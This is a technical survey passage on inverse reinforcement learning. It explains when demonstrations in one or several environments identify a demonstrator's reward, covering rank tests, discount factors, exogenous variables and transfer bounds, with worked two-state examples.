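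Some methods produced worse matches with more data. Hudson and colleagues suspect that these methods learned which roads drivers prefer to avoid but reversed the relation between the features and how much preferences vary. A method that learns the typical preference in a context may therefore still misjudge how much people there differ, which matters to a service that wants to avoid late arrivals.

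### Predicting how people drive

*Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions earlier work by Shimosaka and colleagues that used several reward functions to predict driving in diverse environments. In 2020, Nishi and Shimosaka made the reward a function of both the features and the context. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues point out that this model needs the context as a known discrete value. This suits circumstances that an observer can label, such as road type, but a label alone doesn't indicate how similar a new road type is to the old ones.

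*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fitted a separate reward to each driver in NGSIM, a collection of real highway recordings. In the test conditions, the trajectories predicted from a driver's reward were only marginally further from the human ones than in the training conditions. This is evidence that the rewards generalize beyond the recordings used to fit them. But the only context is the driver's identity, so the method needs demonstrations from every new driver.

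### Between the training contexts or beyond them

All these experiments test contexts or situations that were not in the training data, but a new context can still closely resemble the training contexts. A 63-year-old patient is new to a learner trained on patients aged 62 and 64, but her treatment is much easier to predict than a child's.

| Experiment | How the test contexts differ from the training contexts |
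|---|---|
| Grid and driving simulators (Belogolovsky and colleagues) | New random draws from the same distribution |
| Sepsis simulator and records (Belogolovsky and colleagues) | Other patients from the same data |
| Robot arm (Forsey-Smerek and colleagues) | New random situations from the same range, with new priorities |
| Taxi routes (Zhao and Liang) | New destinations in the same road network |
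| Simulated drivers (Hudson and colleagues) | New road features from the same distribution |

The taxi study comes closest to deliberately testing beyond the training contexts. But 664 of the 712 links were destinations, so a destination left out of training probably had neighbours that were included. The network receives distances and road types instead of the destination itself, so its inputs for a trip to an unseen link are much like those for a trip to the link next to it. Applying the same reward in another city would be a harder test. Zhao and Liang also removed a road and showed how the predicted routes changed, but the closure was hypothetical, so they had no real trips to check the predictions against.

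With patient records, researchers could train on people under 70 and test on people over 70, or leave everyone on a ventilator out of the training data. The demonstrations could then fail to show which reward applies to the missing group. For example, the sepsis simulator's non-linear reward changes at a single age, and the training patients included people on both sides of that age. If they had all been older, any rule for younger patients would have fitted the demonstrations equally well.

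## When behaviour in two environments determines the reward

The hospital and taxi studies had limited records, so more data might remove some of the uncertainty about the rewards they inferred. Cao and colleagues asked what uncertainty would remain with unlimited data. They assumed an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known $\lambda$, and an observer who knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state and where each action leads. An observer could learn this by watching for long enough if the demonstrator can get from any state to any other, because an entropy-regularised demonstrator eventually tries every action.

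### One free number for every state

Let $V(s)$ be the highest value, entropy bonus included, that the demonstrator can obtain from state $s$. The softmax policy satisfies $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value expected at the next state. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with $v=V$. An observer who knew the demonstrator's values could therefore calculate the reward.

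Behaviour, however, places no restriction on the values. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of a number $v(s)$ for each state, the formula gives exactly one reward that has these values and makes the observed policy optimal. Adding the discounted next value back to this reward confirms the result, since it gives action $a$ the value $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. A softmax over these action values reproduces $\pi$, and the value of the state is again $v(s)$. Because the discount factor is below 1, no other values fit the same reward.

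With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the reward consists of $|S||A|$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent constraints on the reward. This leaves $|S|$ degrees of freedom, one for each state. For example, with 10 states and 5 actions, the reward has 50 unknowns, and knowing the policy perfectly gives only 40 constraints.

If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$, and the demonstrator appears to like its habitual actions for their own sake and ignore their consequences. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. Raising $v$ in one state makes that state look worth reaching, but it also lowers the reward for every action that leads there, so the behaviour stays the same.

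### Two rewards for the same coin toss

Consider two states, $A$ and $B$, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always work. The demonstrator has $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and picks each action half the time in both states. Setting the values of $A$ and $B$ to (0, 0) gives a constant reward, and setting them to (0, 1) gives an uneven one:

| State and action | Constant reward, $v=(0,0)$ | Uneven reward, $v=(0,1)$ |
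|---|---|---|
| $A$, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| $A$, switch | −0.693 | −1.593 |
| $B$, stay | −0.693 | −0.593 |
| $B$, switch | −0.693 | 0.307 |

Under the uneven reward, an action that leads to $A$ gives 0.9 more reward than one that leads to $B$. But being in $B$ is worth 1 more than being in $A$, because an action with the same destination gives 1 more reward when taken from $B$. Discounted by one step, that advantage is also 0.9, so the two effects cancel and the demonstrator is indifferent.

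When the discount factor falls to 0.5, an agent with the constant reward still chooses each action with probability 0.5. For an agent with the uneven reward, the later advantage of $B$ shrinks to 0.5, while the immediate advantage of heading for $A$ is still 0.9. The difference of 0.4 makes the agent stay with probability 0.599 in $A$ and 0.401 in $B$. Nobody could have predicted this change from data at $\gamma=0.9$ alone, however much they had.

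### When potential shaping is not harmless

If two choices of values differ by $u(s)$, the corresponding rewards differ by $u(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')]$, which is potential shaping with $-u$ as the score. Within one environment, the feasible rewards are therefore exactly the shaped versions of the true reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions over a finite number of steps. In that setting, rewards may also differ in places that the demonstrator reaches with probability zero.

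This is consistent with Gleave and Toyer's statement that shaping never changes the optimal policy, because that statement holds only if the added term uses the discount factor and next state of the environment in which the agent acts. In the example, the uneven reward is the constant reward shaped with a score of 0 in $A$ and $-1$ in $B$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this adds $-0.9$ for switching from $A$ to $B$. At $\gamma=0.5$, the term that preserves the optimal policy would be $-0.5$, but the table of rewards still contains $-0.9$. New transition probabilities cause the same problem, because the observer used the old probabilities to average over next states when calculating the table. This is why Fu and colleagues' agent went to the wrong state after the destinations of its actions were swapped.

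### Adding a second environment

Suppose that the observer also sees a demonstrator with the same reward in a second environment, which may differ in its transition probabilities, its discount factor or both. Applying the formula to each environment and setting the two rewards equal gives

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a|s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]=\lambda\log\pi_2(a|s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')]$$

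for every state and action. The policies are known, so these are $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknown values. If they determine $v_1$ up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

Whether they do depends on the equations without the policy terms:

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')]=v_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

Any solution of these equations can be added to the true values without changing either policy. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if every solution has $v_1$ or $v_2$ constant across states. In the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, let $x=v_1(B)-v_1(A)$ and $y=v_2(B)-v_2(A)$. Comparing the equations for staying in the two states gives $0.1x=0.5y$, and comparing staying with switching gives $0.9x=0.5y$. Both hold only if $x=y=0$, so the two environments are value-distinguishing. If the demonstrator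 stays or switches with equal probability at both discount factors, the reward must be constant.

The equations can also have no solution, which would refute the assumption of a shared reward. Given the fair-coin behaviour at $\gamma=0.9$, any shared reward implies that the probabilities of staying in $A$ and in $B$ add up to 1 at $\gamma=0.5$. If the second demonstrator stayed 60% of the time in both states, no shared reward could explain it, because a preference for staying would also have shown up at $\gamma=0.9$.

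Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to the exact policy for a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.95$, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for $\gamma=0.25$, all six fits recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some remaining error. This error was about a tenth as large as before, and they attribute it to the optimiser.

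Amin and colleagues identified the reward by choosing tasks one after another. Two environments can be enough when the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, because the frequencies of its choices measure differences in value. These frequencies also determine the scale of the reward, but only if the observer knows $\lambda$.

### A test that needs no demonstrations

Cao and colleagues did not check in their experiment whether the environments were value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a calculation. Let $P^i_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ in environment $i$, and stack the equations for all actions into one matrix:

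$$M=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by the column of unknowns $(v_1,-v_2)$ gives the known differences $\lambda(\log\pi_2-\log\pi_1)$. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, but its rank, the number of independent columns, is at most $2|S|-1$, because the product is always zero when $v_1$ is $1/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $v_2$ is $1/(1-\gamma_2)$ in every state. Adding these values to $v_1$ and $v_2$ adds 1 to every reward.

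If the rank is exactly $2|S|-1$, there is no other ambiguity, and the observer can solve for the values and put them into the reward formula. If the rank is lower, some change to the reward that is more than a constant leaves both policies intact. The rank condition is thus necessary as well as sufficient. In the two-state example the matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0.5&0\\0&0.1&0&0.5\\1&-0.9&1&-0.5\\-0.9&1&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

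which has rank 3, as required. With $K$ demonstrators, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank $K|S|-1$.

$M$ does not include the policies, so someone who knows the environments can check whether two of them would be enough before recording any demonstrations. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. Random environments are an easy case, though, because their actions have unrelated effects in every state.

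If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The reward is identifiable if and only if the matrix formed by subtracting every other action's transition matrix from that of $a_1$ and stacking the differences has rank $|S|-1$. Any two different discount factors will do, as long as the actions differ enough in where they lead. In their abstract, Cao and colleagues claim identification from two discount factors without stating this condition, but their theorem includes it.

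The chessboard grid on which the agent must move at every step fails the test, because no choice of discount factors can reveal separate constants added to the rewards on black and white cells. Rolland and colleagues' grid of 100 cells passes, because an agent that walks into the edge stays where it is and so doesn't always change colour. They recovered a reward that depended on both the cell and the direction of movement, using either two discount factors or two levels of randomness in the movement at the same discount factor.

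For one class of continuous problems, Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under two different discount factors always determines the reward up to a constant. In these problems, the state and action are single numbers, the action shifts the next state in proportion to its size, and the reward is quadratic. One demonstrator's behaviour leaves two other numbers undetermined. For each of these numbers in turn, the feasible reward coefficients lie on a line. A different discount factor gives a line in another direction, so the two lines can cross only once.

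### When one environment is enough

If the reward depends only on the state, the observer may not need a second environment. All actions in a state then pay the same, so any difference in their probabilities must come from where they lead. Subtracting the reward formula for an action $a_1$ from that for another action $a$ gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_1|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a_1)\big]v(s').$$

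If no $v$ satisfies these equations, no reward of this kind explains the behaviour. If some $v$ does, it is unique up to a constant under the same rank condition as for two discount factors. In the two-state example, the fair coin implies $v(A)=v(B)$, so the reward is constant. This rules out the uneven reward, which differs between staying and switching.

This result also corrects Fu and colleagues' theorem. Cao and colleagues show that the theorem can fail in a decomposable environment when transitions are random, because the actions may be too few or too similar. If an agent has only one action, for example, its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward, however the states are linked. The theorem holds if, in each state, the number of actions with independent effects equals the number of possible next states.

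A known deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount factor. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to stochastic ones. The reward must stay the same over time, and the observer must know what the final state is worth. At the last step, the demonstrator acts on the immediate reward alone because it has no future to consider. With the uneven reward, the demonstrator stays in $A$ with probability 0.5 at every step before the last and 0.711 at the last step. With the constant reward, the probability is 0.5 throughout. An observer who sees the last two steps can therefore tell the rewards apart.

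If the reward may change over time, a deadline no longer helps identify it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives the formula for this case, in which $v_t(s)$ and $v_{t+1}(s')$ replace $v(s)$ and $v(s')$, leaving a free number for every state at every step. The observer can reduce this ambiguity by limiting how often the reward changes or by assuming that the reward is built from a few shared features.

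### Environments that barely pass the test

A reward that passes the rank test can still be hard to recover from real data, which contain errors. Suppose both demonstrators have $\gamma=0.9$, and switching works only half the time in the second environment. The matrix still has rank 3, so the reward is identifiable. But with the uneven reward, the agent would stay in $A$ 52% of the time and in $B$ 48% of the time, compared with 50% in both states for the constant reward. An observer would need about 2,400 choices to detect this difference at two standard errors. Lowering the discount factor to 0.5 raises the probability of staying in $A$ to 59.9%, and the observer would then need only about 100 choices.

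Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by comparing the largest singular value of the equations with the second smallest. The smallest is always zero because of the constant. If the second smallest is also close to zero, small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. In the two-state example, the second smallest value is 0.33 when the discount factor changes and 0.04 when the switch becomes unreliable.

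The transition probabilities usually contain errors too, and these can make a matrix appear to pass when the true one would fail. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true environments pass if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any transition matrix, measured by how far it can stretch a vector of length 1. With two discount factors, the example tolerates an error of 0.18. With the unreliable switch, it tolerates only 0.023. The required number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the second case needs about 60 times as much data to confirm that the reward is identifiable.

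Even when the rank condition holds, an observer who accepts approximate explanations can infer the wrong reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs two environments that satisfy the condition, yet the exact opposite of the true reward makes both demonstrators nearly optimal. A learner that used this reward in a new environment would perform badly. Such failures can occur, for instance, when actions have little influence on the next state. All policies then have similar values under any reward that depends on the state, so requiring near-optimality rules out few rewards.

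*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in an estimated policy affect the estimated reward when there is only one environment. It uses least squares to select one of the feasible rewards, and proves how quickly the estimate approaches that reward as data accumulate. The true reward may be a different member of the feasible set, so the estimate may not approach it even with more data.

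### Variables that the demonstrator cannot influence

Some problems fail the rank test no matter how many environments there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its present value. Stock prices, the weather and customer demand are often modelled this way.

The reason is simple. Let $e$ be the exogenous variable and add an arbitrary amount $g(e)$ to the reward. The expected total that this adds is

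$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(e_t)\right].$$

Since no action affects $e_t$, this total is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. The same holds in every environment where the variable evolves on its own, even if it evolves differently in each. The observer can therefore add a separate constant for each value of $e$. The colour of the chessboard cell is such a variable, because it flips at every step regardless of the agent's move.

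In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues added wind from four directions to their grid, which increased the number of states to 400. The wind pushed the agent one cell further at each step. Adding demonstrators in environments with different winds narrowed down the reward, but having more than four made no further difference. The researchers conjecture that this number is related to the number of wind directions.

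A context that stays fixed during an episode is also exogenous, since its next value always equals its present one. Rolland and colleagues do not discuss contextual Markov decision processes, so what follows is an inference from their theorem. If the reward may depend freely on the context, the observer can add a different constant to the reward in each context without changing any behaviour. The observer therefore cannot learn from demonstrations which context the demonstrator would prefer to be in.

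For the driver with $b=1$ on dry roads and $b=3$ in the rain, overtaking in light traffic is worth 6 when it is dry and 2 when it rains. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 1 to the reward at every step in the rain raises the value of every policy there by 10, so overtaking in the rain is worth 12. The driver still overtakes in both kinds of weather, but overtaking is now worth twice as much in the rain as on dry roads.

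This is harmless as long as nobody can change the context, but an agent that can decide when to travel would wait for rain. The same problem could arise in a hospital. For the patient records, Belogolovsky and colleagues' context included whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. A system that used the inferred reward only to choose drug doses would never compare patients with and without a ventilator. If it could also decide who goes on a ventilator, its choices might depend on constants that the records could not determine. Determining them would require demonstrators who chose the context themselves, such as drivers who postponed a trip because of the weather.

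### Restricting the reward to known features

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features, $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, can remove the ambiguity. With $d$ independent features, the unknowns are the two value functions and the $d$ weights. Rolland and colleagues add a column to the matrix for each feature, along with equations that enforce this form of the reward. If some choice of weights makes the reward constant across all states and actions, identification up to a constant requires a rank of $2|S|+d-1$. If no choice of weights does, a rank of $2|S|+d$ determines the reward exactly.

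They tested this on a standard model of corporate investment. A firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and its productivity, which varies for reasons outside the firm's control. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, so the rank would have to be 799 to identify an unrestricted reward. For two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated, the rank was only 552, which left 248 free numbers. The theorem about exogenous variables makes only 20 of these unavoidable, one constant for each productivity level.

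Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The rank rose to 803, which is $2\times400+3$, and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. Because this restriction assumes that the three weights are the same at every level of productivity, it even determined how much the firm gains from higher productivity, which the firm cannot influence.

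Assumptions about features can settle comparisons between contexts in the same way. If the driver's reward depends only on "fast" and "close", a drive with neither is worth zero in all weather, so the observer cannot add a constant for rain. But a driver who hates being out in the rain would drive the same way as one who doesn't mind it. With one feature for each state, as in some versions of Belogolovsky and colleagues' method, the observer can add a constant again, because adding the same number to all the weights in a row of $W$ changes every state's reward by the same amount within a context.

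Features can also make a single environment sufficient. On the motorway, an optimal driver who overtakes in light traffic could have any $b$ from 2/3 to 4. Suppose instead that he chooses among the three policies by softmax on each drive, with $\lambda=1$ and a known weight of 1 on "fast". The log of the ratio of his probability of overtaking to his probability of pushing through is then $3b-2$. If he overtakes 2.7 times as often as he pushes through, $b$ must be 1.

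### Demonstrators with unknown planning horizons

Using different discount factors requires knowing them, which Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider unrealistic in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They give the example of doctors who take patients off ventilators. Some do so early because they give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition, but nobody knows their discount factors.

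For any assumed discount factors, the observer can set up the same kind of linear equations and check whether a shared reward solves them. Yao and colleagues show that wrong discount factors can lead to equations with no solution, but also to equations with a unique solution that is not the true reward. The two-state example shows how misleading that solution can be. Suppose that one demonstrator tosses a fair coin and another heads for $A$ with probability 0.599, and that their true discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5. Any two different discount factors fit some shared reward:

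| Assumed discount factors (coin-tosser, other) | Inferred immediate advantage of heading for $A$ | Predicted probability of heading for $A$ at $\gamma=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (true) | 0.9 | 0.711 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.802 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.378 |

If the observer is wrong about which demonstrator is more patient, it infers the reverse of their true preference. The reversed reward fits both demonstrators' behaviour perfectly, so the error appears only when the observer predicts someone else's behaviour.

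Yao and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a small test problem with two demonstrators. They tried discount factors in steps of 0.01, and for every pair, some reward explained both demonstrators' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards performed poorly on new tasks. With three demonstrators, only the true discount factors could explain the behaviour, in this problem and in two others. Each additional demonstrator adds $|S||A|$ equations but only $|S|$ unknown values and one unknown discount factor, so a wrong combination of discount factors is less likely to fit by chance.

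However, a third demonstrator does not always help. In the two-state example, the log-odds of heading for $A$ are $0.9-\gamma$, so demonstrators with discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have log-odds of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Discount factors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give the same log-odds if the immediate advantage of $A$ is 0.8 instead of 0.9. The fits in Yao and colleagues' problems were unique because of how those problems were built. Yao and colleagues do not establish when fits are unique in general.

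They also developed two algorithms that search for the discount factors and the reward together. In both, an outer search proposes discount factors and an inner step looks for a reward that fits them. One algorithm extends Ng and Russell's linear programme for optimal demonstrators, and the other extends the maximum causal entropy method. Just adding up the demonstrators' margins can give several of them the same discount factor, so the linear programme has to keep their policies distinguishable. On the small problem, the outer search needed at most 100 proposals, compared with a million for trying every combination of three discount factors.

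For the optimal demonstrators in this problem, the linear programme estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These were in the right order, though they were not the true values, and the inferred reward had an average error of only 0.009 on new tasks. The entropy method had an error of 0.21 because it misestimated the reward of one state. In practice, it also accepts more rewards than the theory suggests, because it only has to match feature expectations to within a tolerance.

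All the formulas above assume that the demonstrator discounts each further step by the same factor, but people and animals may discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines what can be inferred about such agents' rewards from their behaviour.

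## Acting in a new environment on a partly known reward

After two demonstrators, 248 numbers in the investment firm's reward were still undetermined. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what the firm values, but an observer who only wants to predict its investments in a more volatile economy may not need those numbers. After Cao and colleagues described what behaviour leaves undetermined about a reward, researchers asked which of the remaining ambiguities matter in the next environment.

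### Keeping every reward that fits

Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, proposed estimating the whole feasible reward set instead of picking one member by a rule such as Ng and Russell's margin. For an optimal demonstrator, every feasible reward has the form

$$R(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-\zeta(s,a),$$

where $v$ is any number for each state, and $\zeta$ is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or positive for the others. The formula is the one for an entropy-regularised demonstrator with $-\zeta$ in place of $\lambda\log\pi$. Because an optimal demonstrator doesn't reveal how much worse the other actions are, $\zeta$ adds a further unknown for every action not taken.

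A learner that keeps the whole set of feasible rewards can check whether the same behaviour is optimal under all of them in a new environment. Overtaking in light traffic showed that $b$, the driver's dislike of following closely, lies between 2/3 and 4. Suppose that on a three-lane road overtaking has the feature expectations (9, 1) and pushing through has (10, 4). Overtaking is then worth $9-b$, which beats both alternatives for every $b$ in the interval, so the learner can overtake without knowing $b$ exactly. In heavy traffic the best choice depends on $b$, because drivers with $b$ above 2 stay behind the lorry.

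Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sorted ambiguities by the uses they spoil. A source of data leaves certain changes to the reward undetected, and a use of the reward tolerates certain changes. The data are good enough for the use if it tolerates every change they leave undetected. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known $\lambda$, the main cases are:

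| Change to the reward | Does it alter the observed behaviour? | Can it alter the optimal policy in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | No | No |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Yes | No |
| Potential shaping with the old transitions | No | Yes |
| Changing the reward of states that were out of reach | No | Yes |

When the feasible rewards imply different best policies, the learner still has to choose one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning for the centroid, the average of a bounded part of the feasible set, and gives a formula for it. As with Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' averaging over possible goals, the best policy for the average reward has the highest average value over all the rewards in that part. If every $b$ from 2/3 to 4 counts equally, the average is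 7/3, and the learner stays behind the lorry in heavy traffic. Its average loss is 0.8, compared with 1.8 for overtaking.

However, the decision depends on how the learner scales the rewards before averaging them. The same drivers, with the same preferences, can also be described by fixing the weight on "close" at $-1$ and letting the weight on "fast" range from 1/4 to 3/2. The average weight on "fast" is then 0.875, so overtaking in heavy traffic is worth $6\times0.875-3=2.25$ and the learner overtakes. Averaging is a reasonable way to decide under ambiguity, but it gives the learner no new evidence about the driver.

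### When two demonstrators are enough for a third environment

Rolland and colleagues found the exact condition under which the remaining ambiguity is harmless in a given new environment. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix from their rank test for two environments, and $M_{123}$ the larger matrix that includes the new one as a third. Every reward that fits both demonstrators produces optimal behaviour in the third environment if and only if

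$$2|S|-\operatorname{rank}M_{12}=3|S|-\operatorname{rank}M_{123}.$$

The left side counts the free parameters in the reward after two demonstrators, and the right side counts those that would remain after a third demonstration in the new environment. If the counts are equal, the observer would learn nothing more about the reward from the third demonstration, and so can already predict that demonstration. If they differ, some reward fits both demonstrators but leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

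For the investment firm, Rolland and colleagues fitted a reward in two economies where shocks to productivity had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The condition holds for a third economy with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the reward's 248 free numbers do not affect the firm's optimal behaviour there. In the windy grid, four demonstrators facing different mixtures of winds were enough to predict behaviour under any other mixture, although the inferred reward looked quite different from the true one. Both predictions assume that the agent still cannot influence its productivity or the wind.

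Rolland and colleagues also asked whether behaviour under two discount factors predicts behaviour under any other discount factor in the same environment. It does if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leaves the agent in the same place. This condition fails at the edges of a grid. For example, moving left and then right from the left edge leaves the agent one cell further right than moving right and then left. The prediction still worked on their grid, so the condition isn't necessary, but they also give an example with two non-commuting actions in which the prediction fails.

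### Passing the rank test by a narrow margin

Rank conditions assume that the observer knows each policy exactly, but a learner working from recordings can only find a reward under which the demonstrators look nearly optimal. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example in which the opposite of the true reward meets this weaker standard.

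The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The demonstrator receives a reward of 1 for every step in state 1, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to $0.25+\beta$. The two environments pass the rank test for every positive $\beta$.

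With $\beta=0.1$, the demonstrator in state 0 takes the special action 47.6% of the time, while someone with the opposite reward would take it 52.4%. An observer would need about 450 choices to detect this difference at two standard errors. Under the opposite reward, the first demonstrator is exactly optimal and the second loses only 0.013 in value.

Now consider a third environment, where state 1 is inescapable and an agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1. With the true reward, the agent stays in state 0 with probability 0.21 at each step. With the opposite reward, that probability is 0.96, and the value gap, entropy bonus included, is 4.81. (The transition formula printed in the paper describes a different environment, in which the gap would be about 1.1. The reported 4.81 matches the environment described here.)

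A two-dimensional example explains the failure. Each reward is a point on a plane, if we ignore constants. The rewards that fit each demonstrator form a line through the true reward. With perfect data, the two lines cross only at the true reward. Errors in the data widen each line into a strip, and the learner may choose any reward where the strips overlap. This overlap is a small square if the lines cross at a right angle, but a long, thin diamond with corners far from the true reward if they are almost parallel.

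When there are more than two states, principal angles replace the angle between the lines. Let $U_P$ be the set of all potential-shaping terms for environment $P$, which leave behaviour there unchanged. The first principal angle between two such sets is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, which is always zero because both sets contain the constants. The second principal angle, $\theta_2$, is the smallest angle after removing the constants. It is positive exactly when the environments pass the rank test, and its size shows by how much they pass.

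In the example, $\theta_2$ is 3.8 degrees at $\beta=0.1$ and 36 degrees at the largest possible value, $\beta=0.75$. If each strip extends a distance $\delta$ to either side of its line, the farthest corner of the overlap is $\delta/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the true reward. The bound on the value gap grows with the square of this distance:

| Second principal angle | Farthest corner for $\delta=0.1$ | Bound on the value gap, relative to 90° |
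|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.14 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.32 | 5 |
| 10° | 1.15 | 66 |
| 3.8° | 3.0 | about 450 |

The theorem states that if both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the inferred reward, the value gap in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, if an entropy-regularised demonstrator looks nearly optimal under a reward, that reward must lie close to the set of rewards that fit perfectly, which gives the width of the strip. Second, the trigonometry of the diamond limits how far that reward can be from the true one. Third, two rewards that are close, ignoring constants, lead to policies of similar value in every environment.

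The constant $c$ depends on the number of states and actions, the discount factor and $\lambda$, and can be tiny. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and rewards between $-1$ and $1$, $1/c$ includes the factor $2^{12}e^{20}$, which is about two trillion. The formula is therefore useful for comparing pairs of environments but not for certifying a particular reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present it as a worst case and show that a different bonus for randomness, based on Tsallis entropy, removes the exponential factor.

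In the experiment, two demonstrators crossed a grid with the wind blowing north for one and east for the other. A stronger wind increased the second principal angle. As the theorem predicts, the inferred rewards then came closer to the true reward and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rotated action effects.

### Transfer to similar environments

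A learner with one demonstrator cannot hope for a guarantee that covers every environment, but it may get one for environments that resemble the demonstrator's. Here the relevant quantity is the largest principal angle, $\theta_{\max}$, between the old environment and the new one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the value gap, apart from constants, by the larger of

$$\hat\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max},$$

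where $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers possible. More recordings of the demonstrator can reduce the first term but not the second.

Transfer to arbitrary environments requires demonstrations in environments that differ from each other, whereas transfer from a single environment requires a test environment much like it. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ is small whenever the transition probabilities have changed little, but it can also be small when they have changed a lot. Suppose that the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another, whatever the agent does. The angle is zero because the actions have no effect on the next state in either environment, so the same changes to the reward leave the agent's behaviour unchanged in both. The angle is 49 degrees between the first environment of the earlier example and the one with the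 gap of 4.81.

### Choosing the environment that rules out most rewards

A researcher who can choose the environments in which to observe a demonstrator doesn't have to wait for two suitable ones to occur. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a greedy algorithm for a learner that must choose from a given set of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is optimal.

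Let $K$ be the feasible reward set given everything seen so far. By Ng and Russell's condition, each observed policy adds linear inequalities, so $K$ is a region with flat sides. For every environment $E$ on the menu, the learner considers each reward still in $K$ and each policy $\pi$ that would be optimal for it, and calculates how much of $K$ that observation would eliminate. It then picks the environment with the best worst case:

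$$\max_E\ \min_{R\in K}\ \min_{\pi\in\mathrm{OPT}(E,R)}\big[\mathrm{Vol}(K)-\mathrm{Vol}(K\cap K(E,\pi))\big],$$

where $K(E,\pi)$ contains the rewards that make $\pi$ optimal in $E$.

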